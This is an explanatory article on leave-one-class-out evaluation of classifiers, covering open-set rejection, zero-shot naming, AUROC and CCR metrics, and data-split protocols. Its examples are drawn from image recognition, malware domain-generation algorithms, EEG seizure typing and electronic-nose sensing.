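# Testing classifiers on classes left out of training (leave-one-class-out evaluation)

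## What does it mean to test a classifier on a class it has never seen?

Leave-one-class-out evaluation tests a machine-learning classifier on a kind of input that its training data did not contain. The tester removes every example of one class from a dataset sorted into classes, trains the classifier on the rest, and then runs it on the removed class. Researchers apply the test to image recognisers, biometric systems, malware detectors and the filters that screen prompts sent to chatbots. Once in use, all of these encounter unlabelled categories, such as a new malware family or a new style of harmful request.

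A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from training data, which are correctly labelled examples. The tester keeps back other labelled examples, called test data, and compares the classifier's answers on them with the correct labels. The test data must be separate because a program that had merely memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them but fail on other inputs.

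The score from a single split into training and test data depends partly on chance, so testers often use several splits. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been used for testing once. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual for the popular Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with measurements of 150 iris flowers, in which five rounds gave accuracies of 96%, 100%, 96%, 96% and 100%. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with as many parts as there are examples. For the iris data, that means 150 rounds, each training on 149 flowers and testing on one.

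The iris data contain fifty flowers from each of three species. Holding out one flower leaves 49 of its species in the training data, so the classifier is tested on a new flower from a species it has seen. Holding out all fifty removes both the species and its label from training. The 98% average from ordinary cross-validation doesn't measure how the classifier would handle flowers from a species missing from its training data.

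Leave-one-class-out evaluation deliberately removes a class from the training data, which ordinary cross-validation is meant to avoid. The scikit-learn manual shows how this can happen by accident, using a dataset with 45 examples of a common class and 5 of a rare one. When a simple routine splits the dataset into three parts in order, one of the three rounds trains on 34 examples of the common class and none of the rare one. The manual treats this as an engineering fault because some scores become undefined and some programs stop with an error. To prevent it, scikit-learn offers a "stratified" routine that keeps the class proportions roughly equal in every part.

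Leave-one-class-out evaluation is easy to confuse with leave-one-group-out, where the tester removes everything that came from one source, such as all the samples from one patient. Leave-one-group-out shows whether the classifier has learned signs of the disease or quirks of individual patients. The training data usually still includes other patients with the same diagnosis, whereas leave-one-class-out removes every example of the class being tested.

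The held-out class is the one the tester removes from training, and the known classes are those that stay. A class split is a division of a dataset's classes into known and held-out ones. A fold is one round of training and testing with one choice of held-out classes, and it can hold out several at once. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe a standard exercise that trains a classifier on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and holds out the other four.

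### A raccoon among dogs, frogs and birds

Suppose a classifier has three labels, dog, frog and bird, and is given a picture of a raccoon. A typical image classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the probabilities must add up to one. It might give the raccoon 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for bird and 0.10 for frog, and so return "dog". *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013), which first stated this problem formally, uses these animals in a diagram.

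A classifier trained without raccoons has no "raccoon" label. Under forced choice, it must answer with one of the labels it has, such as "frog" or "bird", so every answer it gives for a raccoon is wrong. An excellent classifier and one that picks labels at random both score 0% on raccoons, so you can't use this score to tell which is better.

The 0.70 also doesn't show that the raccoon looks much like a dog. Scheirer and colleagues explain why using the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates two groups with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. If dogs are on one side and frogs and birds are on the other, the label "dog" covers everything on the dogs' side. That region has no outer limit, and most of it contains no training examples. A raccoon that lands there is labeled a dog, however far it is from any actual dog.

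The error can be serious. In *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, Dhifli and Diallo (2016) give the example of a virologist with a newly sequenced genome that may come from a virus no one has described. A forced-choice classifier would assign a new virus to a known type, and the virologist would miss the discovery.

Before running the test, the tester has to define what counts as a right answer. There are four possible definitions, and they require different abilities from the classifier.

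### Four kinds of right answer

The simplest correct response is to reject the input. Under rejection, the classifier may answer that an input belongs to none of the known classes, which is correct for the raccoon. It does not have to name the animal. The usual baseline method rejects an input if its largest class probability is low. This works only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs get low probabilities for every known class, and they may not. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones. A classifier may split its probabilities evenly on a blurred photograph of a dog, even though dog is a known class, and give a sharp photograph of a raccoon a probability of 0.95 for dog.

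A more ambitious tester might want the classifier to name the new class. It can't learn the name from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds, so it needs information about the new class in another form. Zero-shot classification means identifying a class without training examples of it, using its name, a description or a list of attributes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) did this for animals in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and a table rating how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A program can learn the attributes from pictures of some animals and then recognise another animal from its row in the table.

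In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues describe a two-step method. The program predicts the answers to a set of questions about the input, then picks the class with the closest set of answers. Their toy example uses five yes-or-no questions about an animal: does it have fur, have a tail, breathe underwater, eat meat, and move slowly? The answers for a dog are yes, yes, no, yes, no. The answers for a raccoon are more or less the same, so no amount of training would let the program tell the two apart with only these five questions. The method needs a set of questions that gives every class its own pattern of answers.

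In their experiment, nine volunteers thought about 60 everyday words in a brain scanner, and the researchers averaged each person's scans of a word into a single image. Each word was a class with only one image per person, so leaving out an example also left out a class. For each of the 1,770 possible pairs of words, they trained the program on the other 58 words and tested whether it could tell the pair apart. When the descriptions came from people's answers to 218 questions about each word, the program was right 80.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the descriptions came from counts of how often each word appears near 5,000 common words, it was right 69.7% of the time. The scans and held-out words were the same in both cases, so a zero-shot score depends on the description as well as the classifier. It also depends on which answers are allowed. When the 218-question version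 had to choose among all 60 words, including the 59 it had trained on, it ranked the held-out word first in 12 of 540 trials, where chance would give 9.

In security work, the classifier often doesn't need to name the new class. A detector is a two-way classifier, with labels such as "attack" and "harmless", and its positive label covers several types. If one type of attack is left out of training, the correct answer, "attack", is still one of the detector's options, so forced choice is a fair test again. In the animal example, the equivalent would be a mammal classifier trained with dogs as the only mammals and with frogs and birds as the non-mammals. The correct answer for the raccoon would then be "mammal".

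A detector tested on a left-out attack has to recognise it as an attack, which is close to the opposite of rejecting it as unknown. In the definition by Scheirer and colleagues, all unknown classes are negatives, and the aim is to keep the region labelled "dog" small enough that they fall outside it. A detector with an equally tight region around the attacks in its training data would let a new attack through. If the region were fitted around the harmless inputs instead, the new attack would fall outside it, but so would any new kind of harmless input. A good score at rejecting unknown classes is therefore weak evidence that a system will recognise a new attack as an attack.

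Finally, a tester can ignore the output labels and examine the network's internal features, the long list of numbers it computes from each input before the last step turns them into a label. If the raccoon pictures lie close together in those features and apart from the dogs, the network separates the new class, even if it labels every raccoon "dog". This separation is useful for adding a raccoon label later from a handful of examples, or for sorting unlabelled pictures into kinds. Vaze and colleagues list that sorting problem, under the name novel category discovery, as related to open-set recognition.

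### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

In a closed-set test, every class in the test data was also in the training data. An open-set test includes classes that were absent from training. A test of whether a classifier can reject inputs from unseen classes also needs inputs from the training classes, because a classifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score on unseen classes alone.

According to Vaze and colleagues, the classifier in such a test must output the usual probabilities over the known classes and a separate score for whether the input belongs to any of them. The threshold is the value of that score at which the decision switches from accept to reject.

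This example uses five pictures, two of raccoons and one each of a dog, a frog and a bird. The unfamiliarity score is one minus the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and the classifier rejects any picture that scores above the threshold. The numbers are invented, and raccoon B is the same raccoon picture used earlier.

| Picture | Largest probability | Unfamiliarity score |
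|---|---|---|
| Raccoon A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Raccoon B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Frog | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bird | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the classifier rejects raccoon A and the dog. The miss rate is the share of positives that get through. The positives here are the raccoons (in a detector they would be the attacks), and one of the two gets through, so the miss rate is 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless or known inputs that the system wrongly flags or rejects, which here is one of three, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes the classifier reject both raccoons and the dog, so the miss rate falls to 0% and the false alarm rate stays at 33%. Raising it to 0.50 makes the classifier accept both the dog and raccoon B, so the miss rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 0%. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the dog scores higher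 than raccoon B.

Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. With two raccoons and three known animals, there are six pairs to compare. Raccoon A scores above all three known animals. Raccoon B scores above the frog and the bird but below the dog. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

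The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. In the example, the curve's height is 1/2 until the false alarm rate reaches 1/3 and 1 after that, so the area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is convenient but means it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.40 then rejects nothing and the miss rate is 100%. Anyone who deploys a classifier has to choose one threshold, usually without examples of the unseen class.

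### Where the problem came from

Work on naming unseen classes came a little before formal work on rejecting them. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) reported experiments on naming them in character recognition and in a ranking problem in drug discovery, and the brain-scan and animal-classification experiments followed a year later. Researchers in face recognition had dealt with rejection earlier, because some faces match nobody on a system's list. Testers set an operating threshold and did not count a best match that fell short of it.

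Scheirer and colleagues objected that almost all experiments in computer vision were nevertheless closed-set. Their definition asks for a recognition function f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data, λ is a weight, and R_O is the "open space risk". In the simplest version, R_O is the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. The two terms pull against each other. A function that accepted only exact copies of its training dogs would run almost no open space risk and would fail on the next dog.

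They also proposed a measure of how open a test is, from the number of classes in training, in testing and among the targets to be identified:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness is 1 − √(6/7), or about 7%, for the three animals and the raccoon, and about 13% for the CIFAR-10 exercise with six known classes and four held out. The formula depends only on the number of classes, so replacing the raccoon with a goldfish would leave openness unchanged, even though the goldfish might be far easier to tell from a dog.

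Under this definition, the test has to include unknown classes, but somebody must already have labelled examples of them. Scheirer and colleagues accept that the "unknown" classes in an experiment are known ones that the tester has excluded from training. These held-out classes stand in for unknown ones, but they differ from the virologist's new virus because someone has already thought of them, collected examples and named them.

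## How is a leave-one-class-out test run?

A leave-one-class-out test loops over the classes in the dataset, holding out each one in turn. For a classifier that may reject inputs, the loop has eight steps.

1. Choose the held-out class.
2. Remove all of its examples, from the data used for tuning as well as the data used for training.
3. Split the examples of the known classes into a training part, a validation part and a test part.
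4. Train a new classifier on the training part.
5. Set the threshold with the validation part, without using the held-out class.
6. Run the classifier on the held-out class together with the test part, whose known-class examples are new to it.
7. Go back to step 1 with the next class and a fresh classifier, until every class has had its turn.
8. Report the result for each held-out class separately, alongside the results for the known classes.

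Testing a detector follows the same loop, except that the held-out class is one type of attack and the harmless examples stay in the training data throughout.

Step 4 applies to preprocessing as well as to the classifier. In *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026) classified encrypted traffic on anonymity networks such as Tor by the service behind it, such as email, chat or video, holding out one service at a time. They split the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test parts. Before training, they filled in missing values, clipped extreme ones and rescaled the rest, using only the training part to calculate the values these steps required. Otherwise, information about the test data would have reached the classifier through the rescaling.

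The threshold in step 5 needs its own data because a classifier is usually more confident about examples it trained on. A threshold that rejects 5% of the training examples would probably reject more than 5% of new ones.

Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) applied the full procedure to epileptic seizures in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, using 11,296 fifteen-second recordings of brain activity from 206 patients. Four seizure types had enough patients to train on, and the researchers held out each one in turn. They split the data by patient, so the known-class test recordings always came from patients absent from the training data. They set the threshold at the score that would reject 5% of the known-class recordings in the validation set, and they ran the whole test three times, dividing the patients differently each time.

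Seven ways of scoring unfamiliarity detected the held-out type only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58 (chance is 0.5). With one of the seven, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 depending on the held-out type. The classifier was also weak on the types it did know, with an accuracy between 55% and 74% depending on which type was missing. Readers need this accuracy to interpret the AUROC, because a classifier that can't tell the known types apart has little basis for noticing a new one.

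### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 test items each, and the tester holds out one of them. The test then has 900 known items and 100 new ones. The threshold rejects 5% of the known items, which is 45, and the classifier also rejects 62 of the new ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out class | 62 | 38 | 100 |
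| Known classes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the new items that the classifier rejects, here 62%, so the miss rate is 38%. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, which is 62 out of 107, or 58%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, also called the F-measure, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

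Here it comes to 0.60. Plain accuracy is much less informative. The classifier makes the right accept-or-reject decision for 917 of the 1,000 items, or 91.7%, but one that never rejected anything would get 90%.

Precision, unlike recall, depends on how many known items the tester includes for each new one. The table doesn't show how many of the 855 accepted items got the right label, so step 8 also covers the known-class results.

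### Leave-P-Class-Out cross-validation

Dhifli and Diallo wrote a more general version of the loop as an algorithm. The tester supplies a labelled dataset, a classifier and three numbers: P, the number of classes to hold out at once; N, the number of cross-validation parts; and α, the maximum number of class combinations to try. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. List every possible combination of P classes.
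2. Start a loop that runs until α combinations have had a turn or the list is empty.
3. Pick one combination from the list at random.
4. Set aside every example of the classes in it.
5. Split the remaining examples into a training set and a test set, as in N-part cross-validation.
6. Train the classifier on the training set.
7. Add all the examples set aside in line 4 to the test set.
8. Have the classifier predict a label, or "unknown", for everything in the test set.
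9. Store the scores, and go back to line 5 until all N parts have had a turn.
10. Cross the combination off the list, reduce α by one and return to line 2.

With P = 1 and α at least as large as the number of classes, this is a leave-one-class-out test with ordinary cross-validation inside it. With larger P, there are soon too many combinations of classes to test them all. For example, there are 252 ways to hold out five of the ten digits in a handwriting dataset. Dhifli and Diallo set α to 10 and N to 5, so they tried ten of the 252 combinations and trained 50 times.

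As a side effect, line 7 over-represents the held-out class in the test sets, because each one gets all the held-out examples but only 1/N of the known ones. The handwriting dataset has 1,797 images, about 180 per digit. With one digit held out and N = 5, each test set has about 323 known images and 180 new ones, so the held-out digit makes up 36% of the test set although it is only a tenth of the data.

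The effect is larger in their test on faces, which used ten pictures each of 40 people. With 32 people held out, each test set has 320 pictures of strangers and about 16 pictures of the eight known people. Dhifli and Diallo reported an F-measure of almost 95%, averaged over the labels, weighted by each label's number of test pictures. But if the 32 strangers share one "unknown" label, a program that rejected every picture would score about 93%, so the 95% is weak evidence that their method can recognise any of the eight known people.

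The algorithm also doesn't set aside validation data, which is needed to search for a classifier's best settings. Dhifli and Diallo's own classifier draws a sphere around the training examples of each class and rejects whatever falls outside all the spheres. Dhifli and Diallo tried one version with a fixed setting for how far to widen or shrink the spheres, and another with the best setting a search could find. That search needs held-back data of its own.

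### The six-part split

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a data split that allows for tuning. Out-of-distribution detection is the wider task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, including inputs from a new class. They divide the data by class, into the known classes and three separate groups of other classes, and by example, into training, validation and test parts. Together these divisions give six subsets.

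| | Known classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the classifier its labels | Show it examples of "none of these" |
| Validation | Set the threshold and decide when to stop training | Tune the rejection method |
| Test | Measure accuracy and false alarms | Measure recall on new classes |

The three cells on the right hold different classes. With the ten digits, a tester might make 0 to 5 the known classes, use 6 as the training example of "none of these", tune on 7 and test on 8 and 9. Only 8 and 9 are held-out classes in the strict sense. Some of these cells can be empty. The top two are empty in the eight-step loop because the tester sets the threshold from known classes alone.

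That simpler arrangement can be used to set the false alarm rate, but not to find out which of two rejection methods, or which setting of one method, catches more new classes. For that, the tester needs some examples from outside the known classes, and the choice of examples matters a great deal.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed that using the same outsiders for tuning and testing can exaggerate how well a detector works. They trained a network to tell one image dataset from another, such as photographs of objects from handwritten digits. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets. When they replaced the second dataset with a third that the network had never seen, average accuracy fell to 68%, where chance is 50%. The network had learned to distinguish two particular datasets, which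 is easier than learning to recognize any image that falls outside the first.

For years, some researchers chose their settings using the test examples, which tends to make results look too good. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports this mistake in several well-known papers. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark had a related fault, because some classes that methods could train on as outsiders also appeared in the test. The new version requires separate classes for each purpose. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, for example, it reserves 1,000 images from 20 outside categories for tuning and never tests on those categories. Recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the same rule.

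Keeping the classes separate removes the unfair advantage, but the choice of tuning classes still affects the result. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading methods on different sets of outside images and found that the ranking of the methods could change with the tuning set. They instead tune by leaving classes out within the training data. In each of many rounds, they remove a few known classes at random and retrain the network without them. They then find the settings that best separate the removed classes from the rest, on average across the rounds, and apply those settings to the original network, which trained on all the known classes.

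Tuning on left-out classes needs no outside data, but it doesn't always work as well as tuning on well-chosen outside images. For a method with seven adjustable settings, tested on CIFAR-10 and the more difficult outside images, the AUROC was 0.868 when tuned on left-out classes and 0.897 when tuned on the benchmark's tuning images. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, tuning on left-out classes did slightly better, at 0.827 against 0.822.

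### Ninety-four families of malware addresses

One of the largest published leave-one-class-out tests concerns malware that has to contact the attacker who controls it. Defenders could block the malware if it always used the same web address, so many families include a domain-generation algorithm, a small program that produces a long list of addresses. The attacker, who can compute the same list, registers one address in advance, and the malware tries the addresses one by one. Defenders can identify the malware on an infected machine with a classifier that matches an address to the algorithm that produced it, as long as the classifier was trained on addresses from that algorithm.

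In *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information*, Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer (2022) tested whether such a classifier could also flag addresses from an algorithm absent from its training data. They collected up to 10,000 addresses from each of 94 algorithms, plus 10,000 harmless ones, and held out each algorithm in turn, with five folds for each. This gave 470 evaluations for every method and setting, and 59,690 evaluated classifiers in all. They call the design "leave-one-group-out", but their groups are classes, so it is a leave-one-class-out test in the sense used here.

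Their best single method checks the classifier's answer against a written pattern. For each known algorithm, the researchers recorded the length, characters and endings of its addresses. Addresses from one called fobber, for example, have 10 to 17 letters followed by .com or .net. If the classifier answers "fobber" for an address that doesn't fit, the system reports a new algorithm instead. They compared this with the usual baseline, which rejects an address if the classifier's largest probability is too low. These were the average scores in 2022:

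| Method | F1, known classes | F1, held-out class | Precision, held-out class | Recall, held-out class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pattern check | 80.1% | 31.8% | 42.6% | 32.6% |
| Low probability, lenient threshold | 79.4% | 13.2% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| Low probability, strict threshold | 75.9% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 52.1% |

The lenient threshold for each known algorithm was the lowest probability among the training addresses that the classifier had labelled correctly. The strict threshold was set to reject a tenth of those addresses. It had the highest recall in the table, 52.1%, but was nearly useless because more than 95% of its rejections were wrong. Each round had at most 2,000 addresses from the held-out algorithm and roughly 110,000 others, so wrongly rejecting a tenth of the others produces about 11,000 false alarms, more than five times the size of the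 held-out class.

The pattern check slightly improved the score for the known classes. Its 31.8% for held-out classes is an average over widely varying results. The F1 score was above 80% for 14 of the 94 algorithms, and the highest was 97%. The median was 19%, and some algorithms scored zero.

Drichel and colleagues could explain many of the failures. The classifier attributed more than 90% of emotet's addresses to another algorithm, ramnit, whose pattern also fits every emotet address. In other cases no method could have succeeded from the address alone, since vidro also generates 79% of the distinct addresses that oderoor generates. The average alone does not show that the system reliably detects some new algorithms and misses others.

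The task was also harder than deciding whether an address is malicious. In an earlier test that Drichel and colleagues cite, a detector caught 96.4% of addresses from held-out algorithms on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.24%.

### What the test costs, and cheaper versions

A leave-one-class-out test needs one training run for each class, whereas an ordinary test with a single split needs only one. Cross-validation multiplies the number of runs by the number of parts the data is divided into. Drichel and colleagues could retrain their network in under 15 minutes, so 470 runs would take one machine up to five days. Kirchheim and colleagues needed about 113 hours on two A100 processors to measure how much scores vary across 1,000 random class splits per dataset. Tuning on left-out classes adds another loop. With ten classes, holding out each one for the test and then each of the other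 nine for tuning takes 100 runs instead of ten. Mondal and colleagues warn that repeated retraining can take too much computation for large language models.

Holding out classes in groups reduces the number of runs. A dataset with 100 classes needs ten runs instead of 100 if ten classes are held out each time. But the classifier in each run then knows 90 classes instead of 99, which probably makes the test easier. As Drichel and colleagues point out, the more classes a classifier knows, the more likely it is to mistake a new class for one of them.

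Another way is to train the network once on all the classes and then retrain only its last layer, leaving out one class each time. The earlier layers, which compute the features and make up most of the network, stay frozen, so each retraining takes little time. The fastest variant involves no retraining and only deletes the held-out class from the list of possible answers. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that after this deletion the network never gives the deleted label again and all its features are unchanged.

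So the features still come from training on the class that is supposed to be new. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) measured how much difference this makes on CIFAR-10. The experimenters froze a network's features, trained a new last layer on all ten classes, and checked how often it recognised the class in question. If the original network had trained on that class, the answer was 98.2%. If they had retrained the whole network without it, the answer was 45.1%. (That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so features learned from nine classes carry some information about a tenth.)

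A test that retrains only the last layer uses the 98.2% features, but the classifier it is meant to imitate would have the 45.1% features. Features that already separate the held-out class from the others should make that class easier to reject, so the test's score will probably be too high.

"Machine unlearning" methods are more elaborate shortcuts that try to remove the effect of some training data from a finished network without starting over. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that after four such methods the network almost never gave the removed label, yet a new last layer could still recognise the class 70% to 83% of the time. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that this happens because the methods it examined mainly changed the last layer and left the class's features in place below it.

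As a compromise, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues started every round of their seizure test from the same network, which had learned from brain recordings without seizure labels. They then retrained 17.3% of it on the three known seizure types. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, and the network is never trained on labels of the held-out type, although the unlabelled recordings may have included seizures of that type.

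## How do the results depend on which answers the classifier may give?

Researchers often use "closed-set" and "open-set" to describe both which classes the test data contain and which answers the classifier may give. The two can vary separately, so there are four kinds of test.

| | Only known labels allowed | "Unknown" or new names also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from known classes only | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after false alarms |
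| Test data from known and held-out classes | Forced choice | Rejection or naming |

In image recognition, "closed-set" usually means the top left cell and "open-set" the bottom right one. Strictly, both terms describe only the test data, which are the rows of the table. The top right cell shows how much the option to reject lowers accuracy when the test data contain no new classes. If a classifier rejects 5% of known inputs, it would usually have labelled some of them correctly.

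In biometrics, a person or animal counts as known if the system has a reference image of it on file, even if the network that compares the images never trained on that individual. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) reports that one system for recognising cattle by their muzzles named 99.5% of the animals correctly in the closed-set test. In the open-set test, the system could also answer that an animal was not on file. It then accepted and correctly named 98.3% of the animals on file when the threshold let through 10% of those not on file, and 93.6% when it let through 0.1%.

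Zero-shot research has a third convention. Its traditional test uses only data from held-out classes and allows only the names of those classes as answers, so it doesn't fit into the table. Scores called "open-set" or "unseen-class" may therefore measure quite different things in different fields.

### Forced choice

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 855 of 900 items from known classes, or 95%. The tester then adds 100 items from a held-out class but allows only the known labels. All 100 new answers must be wrong, so overall accuracy falls to 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5%.

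That fall of 9.5 points reflects only the mix of items. Under forced choice, overall accuracy is the accuracy on known items multiplied by their share of the test data. The same classifier would score 94.0% with 10 new items instead of 100, and 47.5% with 900. A report that accuracy "dropped to 85.5% on unseen classes" therefore describes the tester's choice of how many new items to include.

Forced choice is still a fair test for detectors. With other classifiers, it can show which known class a new class is mistaken for, as it did with emotet and ramnit in the test on malware addresses.

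### Scores for rejecting an input

The familiarity scores that researchers use most often for rejection come from the last step of the network. For each known class k the network computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability, the usual baseline, is the largest of these p_k, and the maximum logit is the largest z_k. The two scores can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In an invented example, a dog picture has logits of 10 for dog, 9 for bird and 8 for frog, and a raccoon picture has logits of 2, 1 and 0. Both pictures get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so no threshold on the maximum probability can separate them. The maximum logits are 10 and 2, so a threshold of 5 accepts the dog and rejects the raccoon.

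Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit for this reason. Images from new classes tend to produce features of smaller overall size, and softmax removes much of the information about size. In the CIFAR-10 exercise with six known classes, switching from the maximum probability to the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936. The energy score, also popular, is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, and it is 10.4 for the dog and 2.4 for the raccoon.

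Other scores do not use the logits and instead measure how far the input's features lie from those of the known classes. The choice of score can greatly affect the results, as Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) found in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*. They used an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that identifies smells, on oak seedlings infected with one of five root diseases and on an uninfected control, and held out each disease in turn. The classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate on the known classes.

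Scoring familiarity by the network's maximum softmax probability gave an average AUROC of 0.57 for the held-out disease, which is close to chance. With the same network, scoring it by the distance from the input's features to the average features of the nearest known class, adjusted for how widely the features normally spread, gave 0.97.

On a second dataset, with six gases recorded over three years, the order reversed. The feature distance had an AUROC of 0.63, the softmax probability 0.68, and an average of the probabilities from the network and a support vector machine 0.77. The sensors had drifted, and Siwek and colleagues suggest that this may have shifted the test readings relative to the class averages, though they did not isolate the cause. With only five diseases and six gases, none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The results don't establish which score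 is best, but they show that a failure to recognise a new class may be due to the score rather than the network.

### Measuring labels and rejections together

AUROC ignores whether the known inputs get the right labels, and plain accuracy on the known classes ignores how well the classifier rejects new ones. The open-set classification rate takes both into account. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, define two rates for a familiarity threshold θ:

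CCR(θ) = share of known items that get the right label and score at least θ

FPR(θ) = share of new items that score at least θ

CCR is the correct classification rate. FPR is the false positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as known", so it equals the miss rate for new items. The cattle figures above are CCRs at fixed FPRs, under other names. Lowering θ raises both rates, and plotting CCR against FPR as θ changes gives a curve. The area under this curve is the usual summary. It can't exceed the accuracy on known classes, because a known item with the wrong label doesn't count toward CCR at any threshold.

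The five pictures from the earlier AUROC example show the difference. From most to least familiar, they were the bird, the frog, raccoon B, the dog and raccoon A, which gave an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. If the classifier labels all three known animals correctly, the area under the new curve is also 5/6. If it labels the frog "bird" instead, the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the scores are the same. Before raccoon B is accepted, the bird is the only accepted picture with a correct label, so the CCR is 1/3. After that, the dog can be accepted too, which raises the CCR to 2/3. The area is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.50.

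The choice of measure can change which method wins. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, compared several ways of training a network on bird species, using the maximum logit to reject unfamiliar species. Contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of other classes apart. These are the results for the easier set of held-out species:

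| Training method | Accuracy, known species | AUROC | Area under the CCR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 0.832 | 0.744 |
| Contrastive | 78.2% | 0.885 | 0.726 |
| SpHOR | 90.8% | 0.917 | 0.857 |

Contrastive training scores better than standard training on AUROC but worse on the combined measure, because it mislabels more of the known birds. Someone who only wants to set aside unfamiliar birds for an expert could still reasonably prefer the contrastive version.

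A cruder measure multiplies accuracy by AUROC. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this product to compare systems that detect attacks on computer networks. The new system had the highest product, with a much higher AUROC than its rivals but lower accuracy on known classes. However, the product doesn't reflect which known items were mislabelled, and errors do less harm if they are mostly on items the threshold would have rejected anyway. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Vaze and colleagues reported an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUROC of 0.787 on the easier new classes. The product is 0.62, but the area under the CCR curve was 0.67.

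Areas also average over thresholds that nobody would use, so some researchers report the CCR at one fixed miss rate, as *SmoothOperator* (2026) does at 5%. In the seizure test by Bakhtiarvand and colleagues, the best score had a CCR of about 16% when the threshold let through 10% of the held-out recordings. At that threshold, the system would have rejected or mislabeled about five out of six recordings of seizure types it was trained on.

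### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes were also better at noticing new ones, although one might expect specialisation to make them worse. They trained three methods on the standard small image benchmarks, with five class splits each, and compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC. The correlation was 0.95.

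The same comparison on ImageNet used 1,000 known classes and networks of many designs. The correlation was 0.88 when the new classes closely resembled the known ones (the "hard" split) and 0.63 when they did not (the "easy" split). Among networks of a single design, ResNet, it was 0.99 on the hard split and 1.00 on the easy split.

On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 held out, the published AUROC for the softmax baseline was 0.577, and the best specialised method had reached 0.793. Vaze and colleagues trained the baseline for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and slightly softened target labels. These changes alone raised its AUROC to 0.827, and using the maximum logit as the score raised it to 0.830. When they gave a leading specialised method the same training, its average over six benchmarks was almost identical to the baseline's, so much of the apparent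 progress in rejection may have come from better ordinary training.

So a paper that proposes a new rejection method should also report accuracy on the known classes, and should compare methods that had the same training. Improving a weak classifier is also a sensible first step towards better rejection. But the correlation isn't enough to infer the AUROC from the accuracy. The 0.95 comes from pooling datasets of very different difficulty, and may partly reflect only that handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both classification and rejection.

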